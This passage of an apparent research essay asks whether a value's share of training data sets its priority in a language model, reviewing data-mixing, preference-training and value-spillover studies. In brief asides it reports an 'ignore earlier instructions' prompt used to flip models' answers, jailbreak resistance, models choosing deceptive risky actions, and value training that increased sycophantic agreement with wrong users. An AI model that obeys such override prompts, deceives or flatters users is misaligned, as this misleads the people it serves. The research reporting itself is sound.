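Repeating a source more often may not be enough for a model to learn it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25 percent of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, it still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The threshold was lower for larger models, so tests on a small proxy model can make a source look useless even though a large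 model would learn from it.

The exact percentages depend on the number of biographies and the size of the model, so we can't use them to estimate how many texts a model needs to learn loyalty. But they show that a modest increase in share can have no effect in one model and a large effect in another. Gu and colleagues also found that models memorised more in total when some biographies were dropped at random and the rest appeared more often. A curator might get a similar gain by concentrating on fewer loyalty texts, but those texts would cover fewer of the situations in which loyalty matters.

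Skewed data also helps early in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that models first learn general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is, and then stop improving for a while. During this plateau they develop the internal mechanisms for linking a name to facts about that person, and they learn about individuals only afterwards. The plateau is shorter when a few people appear very often in the data, because the model sees the same links repeatedly. After the plateau, uniform data works better because the model's total knowledge is limited by how little it has learned about the rarest people.

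The plateau was shortest when frequency was proportional to 1 over rank raised to a power between 0.6 and 0.8. If natural frequencies are proportional to 1 over rank, as they roughly are for words, a sampling exponent of 0.6 to 0.8 produces the same distribution. Training first on a subset of people and later on everyone in equal shares worked even better. This suggests that the choice between skewed and flat data depends partly on the stage of training, and that a curator could preserve the skew early and flatten it later.

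Both frequency and difficulty affect what models learn first. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), models learned more common tasks first at all four levels of skew in task frequency. When the skew was steeper, they used extra capacity to refine the common tasks instead of learning rare ones. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), models learned easier problems before harder ones with both uniform and power-law data. A rare value with simple applications might therefore be easier to learn than a common one with many exceptions.

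In *Pre-trained Models Perform the Best When Token Distributions Follow Zipf's Law*, He, Zeng and Jiang (2025) varied the size of the vocabulary of tokens they split text into. They didn't change how much of the text was about any subject, so their evidence seems to support skew less strongly than the title does, and their results are little help in deciding whether to flatten the shares of values.

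### Are norms like facts about invented people?

Pan and colleagues limit their work to factual knowledge, and it may not apply to norms. Zucchet and colleagues designed their biographies so that no fact follows from another, but norms overlap much more. A story about keeping a friend's secret can teach a model about loyalty, promises and honesty, so the model can learn about a rare value from texts that a curator filed under a common one.

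Norms are also few compared with facts. A large model probably has enough capacity to learn that people should keep their promises, but it might still fail to learn details such as when loyalty to a colleague excuses silence. These cases are numerous and individually rare, which makes them more like biographies. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, small models that hadn't learned where people worked tended to answer "New York", the most common city. A model that had learned too little about loyalty might similarly give whatever verdict was most common in its data.

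Gu and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they repeated their test with a general skill, calculating the slope between two points, instead of memorised facts. But a slope has only one right answer, while two values can both reasonably apply to the same case.

Experiments on orderings bear more directly on which values take priority. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained on 100 different orderings of the same items, each with its own cue. The prediction is that a learner should store an ordering when a few orderings dominate the data, and work it out from context when they are more evenly spread. If rankings of values behave the same way, a model trained mostly on a few rankings would tend to learn a fixed ranking, while a more even mix would favour judging each case by its circumstances. That is still a guess, and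 it concerns how evenly the rankings occur, which can be very uneven even when a curator gives every value equal coverage, as when honesty beats loyalty in every example.

### What the weights optimise

None of these methods or experiments measures value priority. DoReMi's tests measure prediction and question answering, Yuan and colleagues' measure general ability, and the synthetic experiments mostly measure factual recall. In their survey of data mixing, Liu and colleagues define the best model as the one with the highest overall performance on practical tasks, and describe prediction loss as a stand-in for that performance.

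Prediction loss is a poor measure of moral judgment. A story in which someone lies for a friend can be just as predictable as one in which they refuse. A model with a low loss on texts about loyalty is good at predicting what such texts contain, but it could take either side in a real conflict. Similarly, DoReMi focuses on the source where the model's predictions have the most room to improve, whether or not that source's values have been neglected.

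Curators could give some of these methods a different target. Liu and colleagues describe a two-level approach, in which the inner level trains a model on weighted data and the outer level adjusts the weights to improve results on validation data. Curators could use moral dilemmas with preferred answers as the validation data, and search for the weights that best reproduce those answers. But someone would first have to write the answers, and so decide, for example, when honesty should give way to loyalty. The search would also work only if changing a value's share of the data changes how the model ranks that value.

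## Does a value's share of the data decide its rank in the model?

Changing two values' shares of the training data can reverse which one the model favors when they conflict. Whether it does depends on how the curator categorizes the texts in which they conflict.

### How reweighting can reverse a conflict

A curator might have 1,000 texts in which honesty and kindness conflict, such as a story about a man whose friend asks what he thought of her dull novel. Honesty takes priority in 700 of them and kindness in 300. The curator files each text under the value that takes priority, along with all the other texts about that value. Honesty is common in the corpus and kindness is rare, so the curator halves the weight of every text filed under honesty and triples the weight of every text filed under kindness.

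| Outcome | Texts | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty wins | 700 | 0.5 | 350 |
| Kindness wins | 300 | 3 | 900 |

Honesty now wins 350 out of 1,250, which is 28 percent instead of 70. Nobody has rewritten a single text.

The general rule is easiest to see in odds. If honesty wins a share p of the conflicts, and w is the weight of a text filed under honesty (H) or kindness (K), the new share p′ satisfies

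$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{w_H}{w_K}$$

The odds of honesty to kindness start at 7 to 3, and the weights divide them by six, which gives 7 to 18. Kindness ranks above honesty when each kindness text weighs more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as much as an honesty text.

Ordinary flattening can easily go that far. With a sampling exponent of a, each text in a category of n texts gets a weight proportional to n^(a − 1). If honesty has ten times as many texts as kindness, an exponent of 0.5 makes each kindness text weigh 3.2 times as much as each honesty text, and honesty wins 42 percent of the conflicts. When the two values have equal shares, honesty wins 19 percent. The two values win equally often at an exponent of about 0.63.

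The curator can avoid the reversal by putting the conflict texts in their own category. Every text in that category then has the same weight, so honesty keeps its 70 percent whatever the weight is. The curator can also file each conflict text under both values and average the two weights. Here the average is 1.75, which gives 1,225 to 525, still 70 percent for honesty. Similarly, the advice columnist's archive had no reversal because the curator copied every letter about loyalty, whichever value won.

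A curator could easily classify texts by the value that prevails in them without meaning to. Obi and colleagues' readers, for example, had to put each item in a single category, and a story about telling a painful truth would most naturally go under honesty. A curator who gives extra weight to preference pairs whose preferred answer is the kinder one makes the same mistake, because this adds weight to cases where kindness was chosen over honesty but not the reverse.

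The 28 percent figure doesn't determine which value a model will favour. Suppose 600 of the texts concern serious matters, and honesty wins in all of them, while 400 concern trivial ones, and honesty wins in only 100. After the reweighting, honesty still wins every serious case. Its share of the trivial cases falls from 25 percent to 5, but kindness was already ahead there. A model that distinguishes serious from trivial matters would therefore favour the same value in each as before, while one that had learned only an overall ranking would switch from honesty to kindness. Only experiments can show which of these a model learns.

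### Models can exaggerate the majority

A direct test would be to train the same model twice on one corpus, once with the natural frequencies of values and once with flattened ones, and then give both versions the same dilemmas. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. In a related experiment, described in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, Zeng and Mai (2026) merged three datasets of moral judgments and fine-tuned models on different ratios of moral to general instructions. This changes how much moral text a model sees, but not how much of that text is about honesty rather than kindness. They describe their observations on value tasks as preliminary.

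A more informative substitute keeps the questions fixed and varies the answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with American survey questions to which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They rewrote each training question in 25 ways and built eleven training sets from the same questions, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each set.

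When most of the training answers came from one group, the models gave that group's answers even more often than the training data did. On questions that the training hadn't covered, their answers shifted in the same direction, but less, and mostly when the mix was between 30 and 70 percent.

The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues looked at the probability of every answer instead of only the top one, so the models hadn't simply learned the right proportions and then given the likelier answer every time. It also appeared on the training examples themselves, so it didn't come from generalizing to new questions. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers roughly matched the proportions in the data.

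If conflicts between values work like these opinions, reweighting can change a model's choices by more than it changes the shares in the data. A model trained on the original texts would choose honesty more than 70 percent of the time, and one trained on the reweighted texts would choose it less than 28 percent of the time.

### Balanced data doesn't always restore balance

Liu and colleagues also tested whether balanced data could later correct a lopsided model, and the answer depended on the training method. They first trained eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats over Republicans ranged from 0 to 99 percent, then trained each version again on every mix.

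A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought all eleven models back to equal agreement with both parties when the new mix was between 40 and 60 percent Democratic. With direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training, balanced data left the models close to where they had started, and a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of the other party's answers to reach the middle. When the training included a reinforcement learning method that compares several of the model's own answers, some versions never reached the middle with any mix. Liu and colleagues suggest that such a method gives a model little to learn from when nearly all its sampled answers are the same.

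Giving values equal shares of the data in a late training stage doesn't guarantee that the model will treat them equally. A curator who wants to undo an earlier imbalance may have to overcorrect, by an amount that depends on how strongly the model already favors some values over others.

Models with the same measured preference can also differ in how easily a prompt changes it. In one test, a prompt told the models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. Models that were neutral after the first stage of training and became Democratic in the second switched on 39 percent of the questions where they had sided with Democrats. Models that had been Democratic since the first stage switched on 14 percent. So a value could have the same rank in two models but be much easier to change in one of them.

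Preferences can spread through data that doesn't mention them. Liu and colleagues had partisan models answer 5,000 questions from each of three general tests, one of them in school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up the partisan models' leanings in every combination tried. A curator who counts only value-laden texts would miss any preferences spread through mathematics answers.

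### Conflicts that never appear in the data

Most pairs of values rarely meet in the same text, so a model has to work out many conflicts from others. Preference training commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often one beats the other. Elo ratings make the same kind of assumption. It has the consequence that odds multiply:

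$$\frac{p_{13}}{1-p_{13}} = \frac{p_{12}}{1-p_{12}}\times\frac{p_{23}}{1-p_{23}}$$

Here p₁₂ is the chance that the first option beats the second, and so on. Suppose honesty beats privacy 98 percent of the time and privacy beats loyalty 2 percent of the time. The odds are 49 to 1 and 1 to 49, so honesty and loyalty come out even. If honesty beats privacy 99.9 percent of the time instead, it beats loyalty 95 percent of the time. An increase of less than two points in how often honesty beats privacy raises how often it beats loyalty by 45 points, even though the data contains no text about conflicts between honesty and loyalty.

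Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, derived this result and tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In their training pairs, the first animal beat the second 99 percent of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of five points, and left out comparisons between the first and third. After DPO training, they asked each model 200 times which animal it preferred. The learned preferences jumped from near 0 to near 100 percent after comparatively small changes in the data.

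Some jumps came at mixes where the theory didn't predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli think existing biases in the model or difficulties in training may be responsible. A model's preferences among animals may also be easier to change than its treatment of honesty, so the experiment is better evidence that sudden jumps can happen than that they happen with values.

Xu and Kankanhalli conclude from the theory that strong preferences trade off against robustness, because near-unanimous preferences make a model's other preferences unstable. This gives curators some reason to even out how often each value wins when values conflict, though giving topics equal shares of the data wouldn't do that. But it would be a strange reason to weaken a norm that should win nearly every time, such as the one against killing strangers. Xu and Kankanhalli accept that strong preferences may be better for a model whose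 only job is to suppress unsafe behaviour in a limited domain.

### Fine-tuning sets a stance early

Ordinary training sets aren't designed to vary the verdicts on a fixed set of topics. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how two popular ones affect a model's views. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers generated by a language model. They fine-tuned four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on each dataset, and at regular intervals during training they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

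On immigration, training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.38, and this shift was essentially complete after 9 percent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

Neither dataset was meant to teach views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made the model neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. They think Alpaca made the model supportive because synthetic instruction data tends to be agreeable. If they are right, the answers' general tendency to be neutral or agreeable mattered more than the number of texts about immigration. The two datasets differ in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of any value's share of the data.

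Next, they applied three methods of preference training, using two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report little or no change in the models' stances. This slightly understates the effect, since one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, but most of the changes they list for UltraFeedback are much smaller. They attribute the small changes to the datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style or tone.

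To check this, they had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They could then label either side as preferred. The results for the small Llama model on immigration varied by method:

- **DPO** raised support by 0.53 when the supportive answers were the preferred ones. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way, because it had started out with little inclination to oppose.
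- **SimPO**, a simpler relative of DPO, raised support by 0.15.
- **PPO**, which trains a separate reward model and penalises the language model for straying from its starting point, changed support by at most 0.02 in either direction. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes.

The number of preference pairs about a value is therefore a poor guide to how much they will affect its rank. Ten thousand pairs about fairness will do little to change its rank if both answers in each pair are equally fair. Even pairs whose answers differ sharply in fairness may have little effect if the training method keeps the model close to its starting point.

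### What a model inherits from pretraining

The same preference data has led to different rankings in different reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models based on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

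Some of the same researchers had earlier found that a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although one developer had trained both on the same preferences. The new study confirmed the pattern with 54 questions and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, skill, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Of the ten answers that the Gemma-based models scored highest, an average of five were about communion and none were about agency. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3, so both families favored communion, but the Gemma-based models did so more strongly.

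Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed during training. In one run on about 77,000 pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. More data narrowed it further, and the two families were close after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point.

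The preference data was the same for every base model, so the shares of values in it can't explain why the rankings differed. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, before any preference training. But they didn't count how often love and freedom came up in the pretraining text. Natural frequencies in that text might explain the difference, but so might other choices the two companies made.

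Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They used a psychological model of polite speech, in which a speaker trades off goals such as being informative and being kind, to track language models' values during reinforcement learning. The values shifted most early in this training, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or the training method.

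### The same texts, early or late

If pretraining matters this much, a value's rank may depend on when its texts appear as well as on how many there are. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by giving models the same texts at different times. They wrote a list of norms for an AI assistant, called a constitution, and had a language model comment on about 10 percent of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Each comment was a first-person reflection on the document up to that point, in light of the constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only 0.55 percent of the training text.

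They trained five versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. One version received the reflections throughout pretraining. Another received exactly the same reflections, but only in midtraining (here, the last phase of pretraining). A third received them at both times, and two versions without reflections served for comparison. All five then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations written in the voice of the reflections.

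Minder and colleagues used Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas to rank 16 values by priority in five versions of a model. The two versions that had seen reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest. The other three, including the one that had seen the reflections late, ranked learning and creativity highest. The early and late versions had learned from the same number of reflections, and the late one saw them over a much shorter stretch of training, so the reflections' share of the data can't explain the difference in rank.

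The early versions' priorities were also closer to the constitution's. The constitution doesn't rank its values, so the researchers had another language model, Claude Fable 5, sort the 16 values into three tiers. This gave an order for 80 of the 120 possible pairs. The two early versions ranked 75 and 65 percent of those pairs in the same order, compared with 28 to 32 percent for the other versions. Random rankings would average 50 percent.

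These figures are less reliable than they look. With only 16 values to rank, none of the five versions differed significantly from chance on its own, and the two early versions had such similar rankings that they hardly count as separate evidence. The error estimates also omit variation between training runs. However, the early versions did behave differently in a related test, which makes a fluke less likely. When a dilemma offered a risky action, such as deceiving people, the version with reflections throughout chose it 18 points less often than the version with ordinary pretraining.

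The reordering didn't appear in a smaller model. Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and all five versions ranked the values in much the same way. Truthfulness came 13th out of 16 in all five. The early reflections did help the smaller model answer questions about the constitution, so it learned from them without changing its priorities. Both the model and the amount of text were smaller, so the experiment can't show which prevented the reordering. The result does suggest that a small test of flattening could miss an effect on priorities that would appear in a larger model.

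### How much do the shares in fine-tuning matter?

Minder and colleagues also varied a share directly, changing the proportion of safety examples in the fine-tuning data from 0 to 60 percent while keeping the total number of examples the same. This had little effect on how well the models followed the constitution or how often they took risky actions. On both measures, the versions with early reflections stayed ahead at every proportion. More safety examples did make the models better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), but most of that gain came from the first 5 percent.

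They didn't report value ranks for these mixtures, so the result is only indirect evidence about priority. The examples also varied how much of the data was about safety in general, whereas flattening would change the balance between particular values. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's moral choices simply follow the shares in its latest training data.

In another test, the researchers removed a norm from fine-tuning by leaving out every example that cited a particular article of the constitution. They then asked questions that called for that article. The version with early reflections still cited it, at 21 percent of its usual rate on average across five articles, while the version with ordinary pretraining never did. Removing the norm from fine-tuning therefore greatly reduced its influence but didn't eliminate what the early reflections had taught.

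Fine-tuning still mattered because it increased the effect of the early reflections. Just before fine-tuning, the version with early reflections chose risky actions only 2.8 points less often than the version without them, and afterwards the gap was 18 points. When the researchers instead fine-tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers, the early reflections made little difference to these choices. The later data had to resemble the reflections for the model to act on what it had learned from them.

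The kind of document the reflections were attached to also mattered. In the main experiment, half the reflections, by document length, commented on harmful text and half on harmless text. In the smaller model, attaching them only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, weakened both constitution following and resistance to jailbreaks. This may be because the norms then appeared in a narrower range of situations. But each restricted version probably also had fewer reflections, which could explain some of the loss. The researchers didn't report value ranks for these versions. If the range of situations is the reason, a curator who raises loyalty's share by repeating a hundred war stories probably won't get the same result as one who adds loyalty to many kinds of text.

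### Do models mistake frequency for importance?

Frequency could also affect rank more crudely, if models treat whatever appears most often in their training data as most important. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found a similar shortcut in factual questions. A model asked whether France or Brazil is larger can answer by area, which is correct, or pick the country mentioned more often in its training data. Brazil is about 15 times the size of France, but France had three times as many mentions in their corpus.

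In one experiment, models with 163 million parameters were trained on natural text plus a small number of sentences that correctly compared countries by area. When these sentences made up 0.1 percent of the data, the models went through three phases. They first favoured the country with more mentions in the data, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one. When the sentences made up 0.01 percent or less, the models never learned to compare areas and kept answering by position.

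Chan and colleagues also compared natural frequencies with flattened ones, and in that respect their study is the closest match to the missing experiment. In natural text, a few countries get most of the mentions. When the researchers selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for more common names became much weaker. When they also evened out the comparison sentences, the preference nearly vanished and the models learned to answer by area sooner. Models trained on natural frequencies kept some of the bias, and late in training they were still more accurate when the right answer was also the more common name. Open models of up to 32 billion parameters went through the same phases in the same order, though not every model showed every phase on every question.

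It isn't clear that this applies to values. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, the models with ordinary pretraining ranked learning first or second, and wisdom and knowledge was the most common category in the preference datasets that Obi and colleagues audited. But nobody has counted the values in the text those models were pretrained on, and resolving a dilemma is a different task from picking the larger of two numbers. Frequency was also a reasonable clue for countries because larger ones tend to get more mentions, whereas values have no known counterpart to area against which to check such a clue.

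The comparison suggests that raw frequency is most likely to matter for values that rarely conflict in the training data. Chan and colleagues' models abandoned the shortcut for the right answer only when they had enough sentences that stated which country was larger. For values, the nearest equivalent is a text in which two values conflict and one of them wins. A model trained on thousands of conflicts between honesty and kindness can rank them with little reliance on how often each word appears. If two values hardly ever conflict in the data, the model may have to rely on something like word frequency, and flattening could then change their ranking even if every conflict text kept its original weight.

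## Does equal data for every value give every value equal weight?

Flattening usually aims for equal counts, such as 4,000 texts about honesty and 4,000 about loyalty. That gives the two values equal weight only if each text affects just the value it is filed under. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu and colleagues gave many values the same amount of data and found that training on one value regularly changes how a model treats others.

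### One value at a time

The 66 values in the study all come from Anthropic's constitution and are specific norms, such as giving honest feedback on creative work or avoiding a preachy tone. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train a separate model on each of their 49 sets of 4,000 preference pairs. They did this with two base models from each of the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, one with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 30 or 32 billion. In a second set of runs, they instead used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic examples per value. They then evaluated every model with the same test, which covered all 66 values.

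The results for each base model and training method form a generalization matrix, with 49 rows for the trained values and 66 columns for the tested values. Each cell shows how training on the row's value changed the model's adherence to the column's value. Each model learned from only one value's data, so the matrix doesn't directly show what happens when a curator mixes equal amounts of data about many values.

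Requiring equal counts left 17 values without DPO results because they had too few public examples. Liu and colleagues tried other quotas and settled on 4,000 pairs as a compromise between more data per value and more values. Any curator who wants equal coverage faces the same choice, because the quota can't exceed the number of examples available for the rarest value included. Synthetic data avoids this problem, and the fine-tuning runs covered all 66 values.

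The counts are also not fully separate, because each preference pair was assigned to a single value even if it was relevant to several. For example, an answer that tells a hopeful poet the poem is weak gives honest feedback on creative work, but it also tells an uncomfortable truth, which is a separate value on the list. A pair with this answer filed under feedback still teaches the model something about uncomfortable truths.

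### The generalization score

The test consists of 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. A language model judges how well the tested model's behaviour fits a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average over all the scenarios involving that value is its adherence. If adherence is a before training and a′ afterwards, the score is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

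Suppose a model's adherence to loyalty is 0.60 and training on honesty raises it to 0.70. The model has gained 0.10 of a possible 0.40, so the score is 0.25. If adherence falls to 0.45 instead, the model has lost 0.15 of its original 0.60, and the score is −0.25. A score of −1 means the model no longer follows the value at all.

Each scenario offers only two actions, so a model that moves towards one value moves away from the other. A positive score therefore means that a value wins more of its conflicts, which makes the score a fairly direct measure of priority.

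Training on a value raised its score by an average of 0.26 to 0.42, depending on the base model and method. The effects on other values were smaller but still considerable. For the smaller Qwen model with DPO, the trained value's score rose by an average of 0.33, while the scores of the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The lowest score in that matrix was −0.79, which means that training on one value reduced adherence to another by almost four fifths of its original level.

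### Side effects of particular values

Arora and colleagues found that when they trained and prompted models to express one value, the answers also expressed related values. For example, creativity also increased innovation, honesty increased respect and transparency, empathy increased understanding, and justice increased fairness. Less predictably, all 15 values they tried made the models' language more validating, and creativity made the models more willing to carry out harmful requests than even deception or violence did.

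Their datasets varied in size, but size poorly predicted the effect on the value being trained. Curiosity had 15,758 preference pairs, more than four times as many as justice, but it appeared in only 14 percent of answers at the standard training setting, compared with 50 percent for justice. The test prompts were about political issues, where justice comes up easily, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much easier justice is to learn. Still, it suggests that a thousand pairs about one value can have a much larger effect than the same number about another.

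Side effects also depend on how a curator defines a value. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with another language model grading its answers. They had a language model write the grading instructions for each value. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong.

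For each of 20 values, Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared a run that emphasised the value with one that suppressed it. The model agreed with users when it shouldn't have in 39.9 percent of test cases after emphasis and 36.9 percent after suppression. Emphasis led to more of this agreement for all 20 values, but the size of the gap varied, reaching 6 percentage points for supportiveness. Every run used the same set of prompts, so differences in the amount of data can't explain these results. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. When they tested 20 values picked at random, emphasis increased agreement for some and reduced it for others.

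### Predicting which values move together

The pattern of spillover is similar across models. When the smaller Olmo and Qwen models were both trained with DPO, their generalization matrices had a correlation of 0.89. For the smaller Olmo model, the correlation between DPO and supervised fine-tuning was only 0.65, though the two methods also used different data. A curator could therefore learn a good deal from measurements on someone else's model if the two models were trained similarly.

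Predicting spillover before training would save compute. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of measuring how similar two values are, then checked whether training on one value helped the more similar values most. The obvious method uses a language model to turn each value's written description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the lists. Its predictions correlated with the actual spillover at just 0.05.

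The best methods reached 0.45. They use activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. One of them averages a model's activations on answers that follow a value, then subtracts the average on answers that go against it. The result is called a persona vector. If two values' persona vectors point in similar directions, training on one value tends to raise the other.

No measure of similarity could have reached 1, because spillover isn't symmetric the way similarity is. For example, training on honesty might raise transparency more than training on transparency raises honesty. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.89. Even the best methods fall well short of that and leave much of the pattern unexplained, but 0.45 is still far more useful than 0.05. A curator who groups values into families by reading their descriptions, the approach behind many existing lists, will learn very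 little about which values a model will learn together.

### How equal data can favour related values

If data about one value also strengthens related values, equal amounts of data for each value should give a group of related values a combined advantage. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but a small matrix of made-up numbers shows how it would work.

| Data about | Effect on honesty | Effect on transparency | Effect on fairness | Effect on loyalty |
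|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Transparency | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Fairness | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Loyalty | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Equal mix of all four** | **0.10** | **0.10** | **0.075** | **0.025** |

Each value responds equally well to its own data. The last row assumes that effects simply add up in proportion to each value's share of the mix. If w is a value's share and G the matrix, the total effect on value j is

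$$\sum_i w_i\,G_{ij}$$

When honesty, transparency, loyalty and fairness each get a quarter of the training data, honesty and transparency gain four times as much as loyalty. Training on either honesty or transparency strengthens the other and weakens loyalty. Training on the other three values neither strengthens nor weakens fairness, and its gain falls in between.

The curator can raise all four values equally by giving honesty and transparency about 21 percent of the data each, fairness 22 percent and loyalty 36 percent. Every value then gains 0.067. Real effects probably don't add up this neatly, and a curator might not want all four values to gain equally. But a curator who does want that has to know the matrix as well as the counts.

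The choice of list can create the same imbalance. At least five of the 66 values from the constitution are about being frank when agreement would be easier:

- giving honest feedback on creative work
- telling uncomfortable truths
- resisting a consensus
- disagreeing with experts
- correcting bad advice

Only one of the 66 values is mainly about honesty and consideration towards third parties. Equal data for every value would give frankness at least five shares and honesty and consideration towards third parties only one. Frankness would also gain whatever the five frankness values add to one another.

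Liu and colleagues came closest to testing such a mix in an experiment with six values at a time. They made 64 random sets of six, chosen to range from closely related to unrelated, and trained the smaller Qwen model on each set with 2,000 preference pairs per value. They put an answer that violated one of the values into the model's side of a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model complied. Models trained on more closely related values resisted better, with a correlation of 0.43, so related values seem to reinforce each other. However, the experiment compared whole sets, so it doesn't show whether an unrelated value gets less weight than related ones in the same mix.

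### The "tax" on changing one value

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured spillover differently. They had models rate actions in everyday scenarios before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken one of ten basic values from psychology, such as security or hedonism. For each scenario, they recorded how far the model's support for each value shifted, then calculated how closely the shifts in each pair of values matched across scenarios. The more closely a value's shifts match those of the other values, the higher its tax.

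This can reveal connections that an average would miss. Suppose an intervention raises a model's support for both security and tradition in half the scenarios and lowers it for both in the other half. The model's average support for each value is unchanged, but the two always rose and fell together, so the tax is high.

The tax measure counts values that improve together in the same way as values that move in opposite directions. Chen and Shen justify the word "tax", which suggests a loss, by arguing that any unintended movement makes the intervention less precise, whether or not the result is welcome. A high tax is therefore a sign that a curator can't change one value alone, but it doesn't show whether the model got worse.

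They steered four models with example answers in the prompt and also fine-tuned one, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Similar gains on the target value could come with different amounts of shared movement. When they used DPO to reduce the Qwen model's support for power, two late checkpoints had gains of 0.105 and 0.109, but overall taxes of 0.134 and 0.158. These differences are modest. More clearly, conformity, tradition and security often moved with many other values, whichever value was the target.

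None of these experiments varied how much data each value had, but they suggest that some values are harder to adjust in isolation than others. The same increase in data could therefore disturb a model's other priorities more or less, depending on the value.

### When equal data would work

A theory from 2024 describes conditions under which equal data comes closer to giving values equal weight. Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, consider a model that learns several concepts at once, which could be moral values, political views or personality traits. Their main assumptions are:

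- Every concept has the same number of examples, half of which fit it and half of which go against it.
- Inside the model, the examples form tight clusters, and each concept varies in its own direction, at right angles to all the others.
- Each answer is a single token, and all the examples in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected answers.

The proof tracks the reward margin, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. If there are K concepts, then with high probability the margin r of every training example satisfies

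$$\frac{\beta^2 t}{8K\tau} \;\le\; r(t) \;\le\; \frac{5\beta^2 t}{K\tau}$$

during the early part of training, where t is time and β and τ are training settings. Adding concepts slows the learning of each one, because K is in the denominator on both sides. The upper limit is also 40 times the lower one. Even under these tidy conditions, the theorem guarantees that the model learns every concept, but it leaves room for the model to learn some much faster than others.

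The same theory shows why overlap matters. The effect of one example on another is proportional to the similarity of their internal representations, multiplied by a factor for whether they share answers. Suppose three values have equal data and the same two possible answers, yes and no. If two of the values have a similarity of 0.5 with each other and none with the third, each of the two learns from its own examples at full strength and from the other's at half strength, so both start out learning 1.5 times as fast as the third.

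Im and Li checked their assumptions on Llama-2-7B, using statements that express traits such as being averse to risk. After they subtracted what all the statements had in common, the vectors for different traits were nearly at right angles. Training on more traits at once also slowed learning, as the theory predicts. So some sets of traits may be separate enough for equal data to work reasonably well. Norms that all govern how an assistant answers questions probably overlap more, as the spillover in Liu and colleagues' results suggests.

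### Putting the priority in the label

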